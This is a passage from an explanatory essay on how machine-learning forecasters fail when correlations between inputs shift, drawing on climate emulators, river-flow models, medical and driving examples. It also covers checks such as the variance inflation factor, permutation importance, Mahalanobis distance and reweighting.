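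The emulators trained with randomised data reproduced the response to seas 4 °C warmer with a typical error of 0.22 °C and matched the speed of the response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Those trained without it did better than the earlier versions but still made clear errors in both tests. Forcing them to conserve energy slowed their response to the quadrupling, but not enough. More data of the old kind would probably not have helped much, since the earlier versions had trained on at least 120 years of it.

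The randomised simulations differ from the others in more than the correlation. They also include carbon dioxide concentrations up to 16 times the recent level and sudden changes that the other data lack, and both probably contribute to the improvement in the quadrupling test. The test with warmer seas better isolates the effect of the correlation. Its carbon dioxide stays at historical levels, and even the training data without randomised simulations included warm climates, though only with two or four times as much carbon dioxide. The main new feature of the test was therefore the combination of a warm climate with historical carbon dioxide. Together with the matched retraining, this is strong evidence that the correlation between the two inputs caused the failure.

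The experiment was possible because the emulator imitates a simulation, which Clark and colleagues could rerun under any conditions they chose. Another version of ACE, trained on a reconstruction of observed weather, responds to warmer seas in a similarly unrealistic way. Researchers can't correct that version the same way, because they can't rerun the real atmosphere with random carbon dioxide levels.

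### Errors that grow with the size of the shift

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) relates the error of climate emulators to the overall change in their inputs, without singling out any pair. The researchers trained 336 networks to stand in for small-scale atmospheric processes, each on one season in one region, and tested each network on the other three seasons.

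Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. They measured the size of the shift by *energy distance*, which compares the typical distance between inputs from different seasons with that between inputs from the same season. Relative error rose with energy distance in every region and for every network design they tested, with exceptions for particular outputs. Some networks had lower error on a season than networks trained on that season.

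The study is good evidence that such emulators get worse as their inputs change, but it provides little evidence about correlation. Energy distance responds to any difference between two distributions, and winter and summer differ in average temperature as well as in how temperature and humidity vary together. Converting each input to its rank within its season before computing the distance would have given that input the same distribution in every season, so any remaining distance would have come only from changes in how the inputs vary together.

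Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested whether errors under a change of season can stand in for errors under climate change. They trained up to 200 networks per region to predict monthly rainfall from three other variables. In three of four regions, the networks that performed best under a change of season also tended to perform best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The researchers found no reliable relationship in the fourth region, and they attribute this to a climate shift too small to reveal differences between networks.

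### River flow in a warmer climate

How much rain reaches a river depends partly on *evaporative demand*, the amount of water the air could take up if the ground were always wet. Demand depends largely on sunlight. Temperature and demand both rise in summer and fall in winter, so temperature is a good proxy for demand in historical records. Under climate change, temperature is likely to rise considerably, while sunlight may change little. A forecaster that uses temperature as a proxy will then predict too much evaporation and too little water in the river.

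In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) compared models of river flow in 212 basins around the Great Lakes. Three were conventional models that represent evaporation explicitly, and the others were versions of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The LSTMs estimated historical flows substantially better. Wi and Steinschneider then added 4 °C to every day's temperature, left rainfall unchanged and recalculated evaporative demand with two formulas. One relies mainly on temperature, while the other also accounts for the energy available from sunlight and gives a smaller rise in demand.

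The conventional models predicted that average river flow would fall by 17 to 25 per cent with the temperature formula, but by only 6 to 9 per cent with the energy formula. The ordinary LSTM predicted a fall of about 20 per cent even when it received evaporative demand calculated with the energy formula. It had the right input but seems to have relied on temperature instead. A version whose structure ties water loss directly to evaporative demand responded to the two formulas much as the conventional models did.

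That comparison makes temperature a likely cause of the error, but the evidence is less firm than for carbon dioxide. Nobody has observed these basins under 4 °C of warming, so the error is measured against other models that assume demand controls evaporation. Adding 4 °C also takes the hottest days beyond the range of the training data. Wi and Steinschneider did not train an LSTM on data in which temperature and demand vary independently, which would be the most direct test.

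Training on more rivers helps with some errors of this kind. In the earlier *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) found that an LSTM trained on 15 basins could predict higher river flow after warming, even with unchanged rainfall. An LSTM trained on more than 500 basins gave more realistic responses. But in the later study, a national LSTM trained on a similar number of basins predicted that flow would fall by about 25 per cent, which they again consider unrealistically large. Warm places also tend to have high evaporative demand, so adding basins adds more examples of the same correlation.

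An LSTM can also respond too weakly to warming. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical tests for river models, applied its warming test to a flood-forecasting LSTM with five random seeds. The response was in the right direction every time, but with three of the seeds it was smaller than the benchmark requires. The network receives daily weather and a fixed description of each basin's climate. Updating that description to match the warmer weather made the response stronger, so the network had attributed part of the effect of climate to the description.

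Daily weather and long-term climate are correlated across the basins in the training data, and warming only the daily weather breaks that correlation. This may explain why the response was too weak, but the test used artificial weather and an average basin, so the network might respond differently in a real basin. The two river cases suggest that a correlation shift can make a predicted response too strong or too weak, depending on which of the correlated inputs changes.

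## Why held-out error does not show the fault

The climate emulators and river networks that failed on new combinations of inputs had done well on data that resembled their training data. Low error on such data is little evidence that a model will predict well after a correlation shift, because data from the training period contain hardly any cases in which the correlated inputs vary separately.

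### Two forecasters that almost always agree

Suppose one forecaster gives two inputs weights of 1 and 0, and another gives them weights of 0.5 each. Their forecasts differ by 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂). If each input has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 2(1 − ρ). This variance is 2 when the inputs are independent, but only 0.02 if their correlation is 0.99 in the training period. The average squared difference between the forecasts is then a hundred times smaller on held-out data from that period than on independent inputs.

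The table gives the expected mean squared error of four forecasters when the target is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1 and the training correlation is 0.99.

| Weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Held-out data, correlation 0.99 | Test correlation 0 | Test correlation −0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.005 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.020 | 3.00 | 4.98 |
| 0.9 and −0.1 | 1.040 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

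The correct forecaster has the lowest held-out error, but it beats the equal split by only half a per cent. The forecaster with weights of 0.9 and −0.1 has the highest held-out error, yet it is nearly as good as the correct one after either shift. Both of its weights are 0.1 too low, which is an error in the combined effect of the inputs. The sum of the inputs varies widely in the training period, so a mistake in the combined effect raises held-out error about 200 times as much as an equally large mistake in the split. If the correct forecaster is not among the candidates, a builder who goes by held-out error will choose the equal split. On independent inputs, the equal split's excess error is 25 times that of the forecaster with weights of 0.9 and −0.1.

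### How many held-out points it would take

The easiest way to detect a small fault is to compare the faulty forecaster with a correct one on the same held-out points. At each point, let *e* be the noise and *δ* the difference between the two forecasts. The squared errors then differ by *δ*² − 2*eδ*. The average of this quantity is the excess error *d*, and its variance is about 4*s*²*d* when *d* is small compared with the noise variance *s*². Over *m* independent points, the measured average has a standard error of about 2*s*√(*d*/*m*). For *d* to equal two standard errors, *m* must be

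16*s*²/*d*.

The earlier ridge forecaster, with a penalty of 0.1 and a training correlation of 0.98, has an in-distribution excess error of about 0.009. With a noise variance of 1, the builder needs about 1,700 independent held-out points for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The measured difference will still fall short of that about half the time, and detecting the fault four times in five takes about 3,500 points. If the inputs were independent of each other, the same forecaster's excess error would be 0.35, and fewer than 60 points would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

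A builder usually has no correct forecaster to compare against, because a builder who had one would use it. The builder sees only a mean squared error of about 1.009 and has to decide whether the last 0.009 is noise. Even if the builder knew that the noise was normal with a variance of exactly 1, the excess would reach two standard errors only with about 94,000 points. In practice nobody knows the noise variance that precisely, so an error of 1.009 looks like a success.

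Three held-out British winters contain only a few hundred days, which are worth even fewer independent points.

### Why other ways of splitting the data rarely help

A random split takes the held-out days from the same winters as the training days, so both sets have the same correlation apart from chance. Cross-validation repeats the split until every day has been held out once, but it averages over the same days. Holding out the most recent winters is a stricter test because it includes anything that changed over time. However, cold and darkness increase together in those winters too. The test reveals the fault only if the correlation weakened, and a few mild January days may hardly affect the average over a whole winter.

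Holding out places instead of times also fails to reveal the fault if the correlation exists everywhere. For example, a forecaster that uses temperature as a proxy for evaporative demand may still predict well on river basins absent from its training data.

Held-out data also share any gaps in the training data. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes two faults in a face classifier that this can hide. If everyone in the training images has black hair, the classifier may be less confident about people with grey hair. If hair colour is correlated with gender in training and the correlation reverses in use, the classifier's predictions reverse too. Only the second case is a correlation shift, but testing on held-out data from a random split would miss both faults.

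More training data does not remove the fault if a cause is missing or badly measured. In the earlier noisy-cause example, the forecaster with the extra input has a lower excess on held-out data than the one without it (0.11 against 0.20), but its excess is 0.63 if the correlation disappears. Because its advantage on held-out data is real, a larger held-out set will show that advantage more reliably, which can make a builder more confident in the wrong choice.

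Bombari and Mondelli found the same conflict in regression on image data. At a fixed penalty, the model depended more on spurious inputs when they were easier to learn or more strongly correlated with the causal inputs, and its in-distribution error was also lower. But if the spurious and causal inputs are independent once the model is in use, greater dependence on the spurious ones raises the theoretical lower limit on the error.

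### Many forecasters with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many forecasters with nearly the same held-out error. They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the forecaster with the lowest in-distribution error has to use a spurious input, as in the noisy-cause example. Two forecasters trained the same way should share a structural fault, but if the procedure is underspecified, they may behave very differently in new conditions, because an arbitrary choice such as the random starting weights determined what each one learned.

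The simplest example is an epidemic forecast from a model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Case counts from those weeks determine this rate but not β and *D* separately.

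For example, β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. In the model, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30 per cent in the second. Holding out some of the early days would not distinguish the two cases, because both fit those days equally well. Reports from more towns at the same early stage would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise.

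D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this model and then fitted the model to the data by gradient descent. The starting value of *D* determined which pair of values the fit returned, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude. A wrong model form cannot explain the failure, because the same model generated the data. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and surveys of how often people meet. The example has no correlated inputs, but the difficulty is the same, since the data determine one combination of two quantities while the forecast depends on another.

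A second example, the *polygenic score*, does involve correlated inputs. It predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants, usually with a linear model. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so analysts group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues used a mostly British population to train 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the same groups. All did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their errors varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. A standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the others.

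This is fairly direct evidence that a builder cannot use held-out error to choose among correlated inputs, because the forecasters were linear and differed mainly in which of several near-duplicate inputs they used. It is weaker evidence that changed correlations caused the errors, since the two populations differ in other ways. The British errors were also so close that chance may explain much of their ranking.

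In a third example, which uses hospital data, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to forecast acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. On ordinary held-out data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard accuracy measure. But the networks could also use signs of hospital routine, such as the timing of blood tests. That timing correlates with risk because most patients are tested in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring are also tested at other times.

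The researchers moved the records to different times of day and removed blood tests that the diagnosis does not require. The scores fell and spread out. The changes affected the predictions of two networks that differed only in their random seed to different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one network were for different patients or moments than in the other. Part of the fall may reflect lost medical information, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests also carry information about health. But in a preliminary experiment, training a network without the time of day did not measurably worsen its performance on ordinary held-out data.

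### Whether the two errors move together

Many researchers still choose models for new conditions by their in-distribution scores, and good evidence supports this practice. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its in-distribution accuracy, using a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 per cent. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained over 99 per cent of the variation when the new photographs came from a repeat of the original collection process, and 98 per cent for satellite images from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

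Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was the task of detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Another arose when they added random noise to ordinary photographs. The straight line explained only 44 per cent of the variation, but when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, it explained 93 per cent.

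Miller and colleagues explain the effect of noise with a theory for linear classifiers. It predicts a straight line if the new covariance matrix of the inputs is a multiple of the old one, but not in general if the matrix changes in other ways. The regression formula gives a similar result. A forecaster whose weights are wrong by *d* has an excess error of *d*ᵀΣ*d*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If all the entries of Σ double, every forecaster's excess error doubles and their order stays the same. A correlation shift changes only some entries, so the order can reverse, as it does in the table of four forecasters. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a straight line after a correlation shift.

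The range of models compared also matters, because in-distribution error can identify a poor model and still not help in choosing between two good ones. Miller and colleagues compared very weak models with very strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost equal scores. In one of D'Amour's experiments, 50 image networks differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

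Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks already trained on the tumour images, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was clearer in a second set of models trained to rely on different features. They also found an inverse relation, of varying strength, in four of five other data sets.

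One explanation is that a spurious input can lower in-distribution error while raising error elsewhere, which has been proved for linear regression when the shift is large enough. For example, let *x* have variance 1, let the target be *x* plus noise of variance 1, and let *z* be the target plus separate noise. The noise in *z* has variance 0.25 in training and 4 in use, so the correlation between *x* and *z* falls from 0.67 to 0.41. A forecaster gives weight *w* to *z* and 1 − *w* to *x*.

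| Weight on *z* | Mean squared error in training conditions | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Both errors fall until the weight reaches 0.2, and then one rises while the other keeps falling. Whether they appear to move together therefore depends on which rows are compared, since they do in the first two rows but not in the last three. Teney and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the tumour images, where accuracy at the new hospital rose to a peak and then fell while in-distribution accuracy kept increasing.

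Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because of how researchers selected the models. Researchers who train every model for the same long time, or discard those with lower in-distribution scores, never see the models that might have done better in new conditions. When Teney and colleagues kept only their own models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation was no longer visible. They acknowledge that they cannot say how common such relations are. They also doubt that more data of the same kind would help, because drawing more samples from a biased distribution does not remove the bias.

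Teney and colleagues suggest that held-out error and out-of-distribution error move together after small shifts and may separate or move in opposite directions after larger ones. For a forecaster, the size of the shift is not enough to determine which happens. Doubling the standard deviation of every input is a large shift, but it leaves the order of the excess errors unchanged. A change in the correlation between inputs can reverse that order even when each input keeps the same distribution.

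More recent work also identifies strong spurious correlations as the difficult case. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated classifier with a reliable shape input and an unreliable colour input. When colour matched the label in 98 per cent of training examples, a classifier fitted in the ordinary way reached nearly 99 per cent accuracy in training but only 14 per cent when the link between colour and label reversed. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent in both conditions, so anyone choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have rejected it. A complete reversal is an extreme test, and the experiment does not show how often anything like it occurs in practice.

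*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how accurate a classifier will be on new data. The methods failed on data sets in which groups of images had a strong spurious correlation between an attribute and the category. The researchers also tested five of the methods on another image collection, divided into seven groups without such a correlation. The five methods' average rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every group. *ODP-Bench* attributes the difference to spurious correlation, which is plausible, but the images and tasks also changed. More elaborate estimates of out-of-distribution accuracy may therefore also fail where held-out error does.

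### A driving planner whose error hardly changed

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for spurious dependence in SparseDrive, a neural network that learned to plan a car's path by imitating human drivers. The usual test on recorded drives measures *displacement error*, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these scores barely change even when the planner receives no information about its surroundings, because they depend mostly on the car's own motion.

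One study removed one detected object at a time from a driving planner's input and measured how far the plan moved. It classed an object as relevant if its position, speed and type meant it could physically affect the car. In 81 frames of real driving, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in a frame typically moved the plan about as much as an average relevant object.

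Guo and colleagues flagged about 1.6 objects per frame that had a large influence but could not plausibly matter, and hid them from the planner. The displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0.00 to 0.08 per cent. They treat this as essentially no change and conclude that displacement error cannot measure spurious dependence.

We would also expect this result if the flagged objects had little effect on the planner overall. Guo and colleagues' stability index, which measures how little the plan changes when irrelevant objects disappear, rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. Even that may overstate the gain, because the index and the procedure for hiding objects use the same physical score. In simulated scenes with planted spurious cues, hiding the flagged objects raised a more independent measure of stability from 0.82 to 0.97, so the method can remove a strong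 dependence. To show that displacement error had hidden a serious fault in SparseDrive, Guo and colleagues would need to test the planner in scenes where the irrelevant objects appear without the events that usually accompanied them in training.

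## Checking a forecaster before and during use

When held-out error is unreliable, a builder can check the training inputs, the forecaster's responses, and the data that arrive during use for signs of spurious correlation. These checks complement tests on generated data, which show how a method performs when a correlation changes but not what a particular forecaster has learned from real records.

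### The training inputs

The easiest first check is a table of the correlations between every pair of inputs, which can be computed without a forecaster or outcome data. The table may not show when an input depends on several others together. For example, if one input is the average of ten independent inputs with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, although together they determine it exactly.

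The builder can use the *variance inflation factor* (VIF) to find inputs that the others largely predict. To calculate it, the builder regresses each input on all the others and computes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the input's variance that the others explain. With only two inputs, R² is the square of their correlation ρ, so the VIF is 2.0 at ρ = 0.7, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

The VIF is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of a least-squares weight. It also gives a quick estimate of how much error could grow if the correlation disappears. By the least-squares formula, the expected excess error on independent inputs is the in-distribution excess times the average VIF, so if every input has a VIF of 50, the excess grows fiftyfold. Many analysts worry once the VIF passes 5 or 10, but like the 0.7 rule, these limits don't account for sample size.

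A low VIF does not rule out a problem. In the earlier noisy-cause example, the reading and the non-causal input have a correlation of about 0.80, which gives a VIF of 2.8. The forecaster still puts more weight on the non-causal input than on the reading because of measurement error in the reading, which the VIF does not reflect.

The correlation and the VIF also miss nonlinear relationships. If *x*₁ is standard normal and *x*₂ is its square, their correlation is 0 and the VIF is 1, even though *x*₁ determines *x*₂. A linear regression on these two inputs can still estimate both weights well. But a neural network can compute the square of *x*₁ itself, so it cannot learn from the training data whether the target depends on *x*₂ or on that square. To find such relationships, the builder can predict each input from the others with a flexible model, measure R² on held-out rows, and put the result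 into the VIF formula.

### How the forecaster responds

Once the forecaster is fitted, the builder can change one input, hold the others fixed, and record how the forecast changes. This test doesn't require observed outcomes, but it does require some outside knowledge of how the forecast should respond. Brenowitz and Bretherton recognised their network's fault this way because they knew that rain does not begin with moist air 12 km up. Clark and colleagues could compare their forecaster's response with that of a physics-based model.

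The size of the change can affect the result. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of *x*₁ for a given *x*₂ is about 0.14. Raising *x*₁ alone by 0.1 therefore usually produces a combination much like those in training, while raising it by 1 moves *x*₁ by about seven of these standard deviations. Both changes give the same slope for a linear forecaster, but for a neural network the small change shows what it learned from the data and the large one shows how it extrapolates. A builder who expects large changes in use should therefore try both.

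A plotted response curve looks equally reliable where there are training data and where there are none. *Predicting to new environments* (2012), a paper on models of where species live, warns that people who plot a model's behaviour tend to overlook new combinations of inputs when each input is within its training range. Shading the parts of the curve that have nearby training examples shows which parts lack them.

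A plausible response is only weak reassurance. The ridge forecaster described earlier gives its two inputs weights of 0.56 and 0.39 when the correct weights are 1 and 0, but its weights would not look odd to someone who thought both inputs might matter.

### Retraining and comparing

Retraining needs less outside knowledge. The builder trains several forecasters that differ only in their random seed or training rows, then compares their forecasts on held-out data and on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Shuffling one input among the held-out rows produces such combinations. The builder doesn't need outcomes because the check only compares the forecasts with each other.

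Least squares gives the same fit whatever the random seed, so the builder has to resample the training rows with replacement instead. With 200 observations, a noise variance of 1 and a training correlation of 0.99, the predictions of two forecasters fitted to different resamples have a mean squared difference of about 0.02 on held-out data and about 1.0 when the inputs are independent of each other. A fiftyfold increase like this shows that the training data hardly determine what the forecaster predicts once the inputs are no longer correlated.

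Even if the forecasters agree, they may share a structural fault. Retraining without one of the inputs can reveal some such faults. In the noisy-cause example, the mean squared difference between forecasts made with and without *x*₂ is 0.09 on held-out data and 0.43 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent. The comparison shows that keeping or dropping *x*₂ will matter if the correlation disappears, but not which forecaster will be right. It also requires one extra training run per input, which may be impractical for a large model.

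### Holding out the unusual periods

If the historical data include periods when the correlation was weak or reversed, the builder can leave those periods out of training and measure the forecaster's error on them. Unlike the comparisons between forecasts, this test uses real outcomes. Fries and colleagues recommend choosing validation data that resemble the conditions of use, while leaving enough data for training and limiting the dependence between the two sets. Their benchmark only partly follows this advice. For the test on the hottest sites, the default validation set is 20 randomly chosen training sites rather than the warmest ones. Fries and colleagues present this default as a reproducible starting point and leave open how much a better choice would help.

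To find unusual periods to hold out, one can regress daylight on temperature over the whole record and choose the weeks when daylight was furthest from the predicted value. This works better than picking the months with the lowest correlation, because correlation falls when the inputs vary less, even if their relationship stays the same. If temperature and daylight have a correlation of 0.95 over several years, the correlation will be about 0.52 in a month when temperature varies only a fifth as much as usual, although every combination in that month is ordinary.

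This test tends to make the forecaster look worse than it will be, because it leaves the most informative days out of training. For normally distributed inputs, the tenth of days with the most unusual combinations contain about 44 per cent of the information that separates the two effects. The builder should put those days back before training the final forecaster. Unusual periods may also differ in other ways, so a high error may have more than one possible cause. A mild January, for example, may also be windy.

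### Why shuffling an input can mislead

Many builders measure an input's importance by *permutation importance*, the increase in error when they shuffle that input's values among the rows. The error rises even for a perfect forecaster, because each row keeps the outcome that went with its original input value. Permutation importance therefore differs from a test at a correlation of 0, although shuffling also breaks the input's correlation with the other inputs.

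If the inputs are closely correlated, shuffling also takes the model outside its training data. A neural network's importance scores then depend on how it happens to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that scores based on shuffling mislead when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. It uses a simulated linear rule, for which the correct order of importance is known, with ten inputs, two of them correlated.

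A linear forecaster extrapolates predictably, but its importance scores still measure how it uses its inputs, not which inputs cause the target. Suppose the target is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.99 in the training data. With the correct weights of 1 and 0, shuffling *x*₁ raises the mean squared error by 2 and shuffling *x*₂ has no effect. With equal weights, shuffling either input raises the error by about 0.5, so *x*₂ appears as important as *x*₁, the only cause.

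*Conditional* permutation avoids most of the extrapolation by shuffling *x*₁ only among rows with similar values of *x*₂. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that this method can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs. Conditional permutation estimates the drop in accuracy after removing an input and refitting the model. In the example with the correct weights, conditional shuffling raises the error by only 0.04, and refitting without *x*₁ raises it by 0.02, because *x*₂ is a very good substitute for *x*₁ as long as the correlation lasts.

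The two scores are more useful together. If ordinary shuffling of an input raises the error a lot but conditional shuffling barely raises it, the forecaster relies on that input even though the training data contain little evidence about its separate effect. This can also be true of a correct forecaster, so a large difference between the scores is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to remove the input.

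### Incoming inputs

When the forecaster is in use, inputs usually arrive before outcomes, so the builder can compare their correlation matrix with that of the training data before the outcomes are known. The comparison has to allow for chance. If two inputs still have a true correlation of 0.95, a sample of 30 independent days will usually give a value between 0.90 and 0.98, and slowly varying inputs will give a wider range. With 20 inputs there are 190 correlations, so about ten will cross a 5 per cent limit even if nothing has changed.

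A month of incoming data may also show a low correlation between inputs because they varied less than they do over a year. Comparing the new points with the regression line from the training period avoids this problem. If they scatter around that line about as widely as the old points did, the relationship between the inputs has probably not changed much.

A correlation describes a whole batch of data, but an operator may need to know whether to trust a single forecast. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point is from the centre of the training data, taking into account how the inputs vary together. For two inputs with mean zero and variance one, its square is

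*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2ρ*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the training correlation is 0.95 and the new point is (1.5, −1.5). Each value is ordinary on its own, since about 13 per cent of normally distributed values are further from the mean. But *D*² is 8.775/0.0975, or 90. For normally distributed data with two inputs, 99 per cent of points have a *D*² below 9.2, so this combination is far outside the training data. The point (1.5, 1.5), which differs only in one sign, has a *D*² of 2.3.

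*Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) explains how to choose the limit. If the inputs are normally distributed, the limit comes from the chi-squared distribution, as the 9.2 above does. Otherwise, the builder can use a high percentile of the distances in the training data.

They also show that the distance determines a point's *leverage*, a standard quantity in regression that equals 1/*n* + *D*²/(*n* − 1) for a training set of *n* points. Multiplying the leverage by the noise variance gives the expected squared error in a least-squares forecast that comes from estimating the weights. With 200 training points and a noise variance of 1, this error is about 0.46 at (1.5, −1.5) and 0.017 at (1.5, 1.5).

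Leverage has no simple equivalent for more complicated models, so Bartley and colleagues use the variance of the forecast. They count a new case as extrapolation if that variance exceeds a limit, such as the largest variance among the training cases. They applied this method to a model that predicts nutrients, algae and water clarity together in more than 7,000 American lakes. The method's main weakness is that a forecaster can be overconfident, as in the example from Puli and colleagues. Disagreement between retrained forecasters can replace the stated variance, although it does not reveal faults that all of them share.

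### Separating new values from new combinations

*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced ExDet, short for "extrapolation detection", a tool for models that predict where a species could live. It gives one score for inputs outside their training range and another for new combinations of inputs within those ranges, and it identifies the inputs that contribute most to each score.

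According to the documentation of GRASS GIS, a mapping program that includes the method, the range score adds up how far each input lies outside its training range. It is zero if every input is within range and negative otherwise. The combination score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, and values above 1 indicate a new combination of inputs. The tool divides the new point's squared distance by the largest squared distance in the training data. For 200 normally distributed training points, that largest value is typically about 11. The point (1.5, −1.5) would then have a range score of 0 and a combination score of about 8.

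Mesgaran and colleagues tried the tool on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. In a worldwide projection, 10,785 points were within the training range of every climate variable, but 6,617 of them (61 per cent) had unfamiliar combinations of those variables. New combinations can therefore be common when a model is applied to new places, though the count does not measure how many predictions were wrong.

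A single flagged point may just be a rare day, so the proportion of flagged points is more informative. With a training correlation of 0.95 and a limit of 9.2, we calculate the following for normally distributed inputs:

| Correlation in use | Share of points above the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0 | 51% |

Even when the correlation has disappeared, about half the points look familiar, because independent inputs often happen to have similar values.

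The distance assumes that the training data form a single oval cloud, so it misses some changes in nonlinear relationships. If *x*₂ was always the square of *x*₁ in training, a point with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 3 breaks that relationship, yet its *D*² is only 2. One faulty sensor reading in the training data can also raise ExDet's limit so far that it flags almost nothing. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, as in the benchmark by Fries and colleagues, can detect more complicated changes, but it needs a batch of new data and responds to changes in the inputs' ranges as well as in how they combine.

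An unfamiliar combination need not produce a bad forecast, and some harmful shifts look exactly like harmless ones when only the inputs are available.

### Comparing relationships once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are available, the builder can measure the error directly. A single running average may hide a serious failure in a few places or weeks, so it is better to calculate the error for each place or period and look at the worst ones. Fries and colleagues found that two neural networks had fairly similar median errors when predicting weekly water loss at the hottest sites. But a tenth of those sites had errors above 0.040 mm per hour with one network and above 0.073 mm per hour with the other.

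If the error has risen, the next step is to check whether the relationship between inputs and target has changed. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models*, compared fitted relationships across the training, validation and test parts of four data sets. For each input, and in each part, they drew a smooth curve of the target's average value. They also divided the input's range into bins and compared the target's average in each bin, with standard errors. If the curves differ by much more than the standard errors, the target's relationship with that input is unstable.

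Two of the data sets simulated a weight on a spring, with position and velocity as inputs and acceleration as the target. In the first, the weight grew heavier at a rate that differed between the three parts. The curves for velocity separated, while those for position stayed close together. In the second, damping and stiffness also changed, and the differences were larger. In the real data, the relationship between temperature and air pollution in Beijing shifted moderately, and the one between wind direction and pollution shifted more. For traffic on an American motorway, the relationship with rain was less stable than the one with cloud.

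The real Beijing data were split by monitoring station, and the real traffic data by temperature band. The same method works for comparing last winter with earlier ones, but because neither dataset was split by time, these results do not show how much such relationships drift over time.

Each curve also covers one input and averages over the others, so it can change when only the correlation between inputs has changed. This may have happened in the spring simulation, where Xia and colleagues report that the association between velocity and acceleration changed in sign as well as size. In their equations, the direct effect of velocity is minus the damping divided by the mass, which is always negative because both are always positive. A change of sign would therefore have to come through position, whose average value at a given velocity can differ between the parts.

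Fitting all the inputs together in each period removes this problem if the inputs include every cause, but the separate weights may be too uncertain to compare. At a correlation of 0.99, with 200 observations in each period and a noise variance of 1, the difference between the two periods' estimates of the same weight has a standard error of about 0.7, so an estimate could move from 1 to 2 by chance. The sum of the two weights is estimated much more precisely, so a change in the combined effect is easier to detect than a change in how that effect is divided between the inputs.

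### Separating a change in inputs from a change in the relationship

A forecaster's error may rise because its inputs are unfamiliar, because the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, or both. Fries and colleagues separate the two causes by *reweighting*, which gives more weight to new cases whose inputs were common in training. If the error is still higher after reweighting, the relationship has probably changed.

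1. Train a classifier on part of the old and new data to estimate *s*, the probability that a case with given inputs is new.
2. Discard new cases with *s* above 0.9, because training contained almost nothing like them.
3. Give each remaining new case a weight of (1 − *s*)/*s*. A case with *s* = 0.2 gets a weight of 4, and one with *s* = 0.8 gets 0.25. Cap the largest 1 per cent of weights so that a few cases do not dominate.
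4. Compare the weighted error on new cases with the error on held-out training data.

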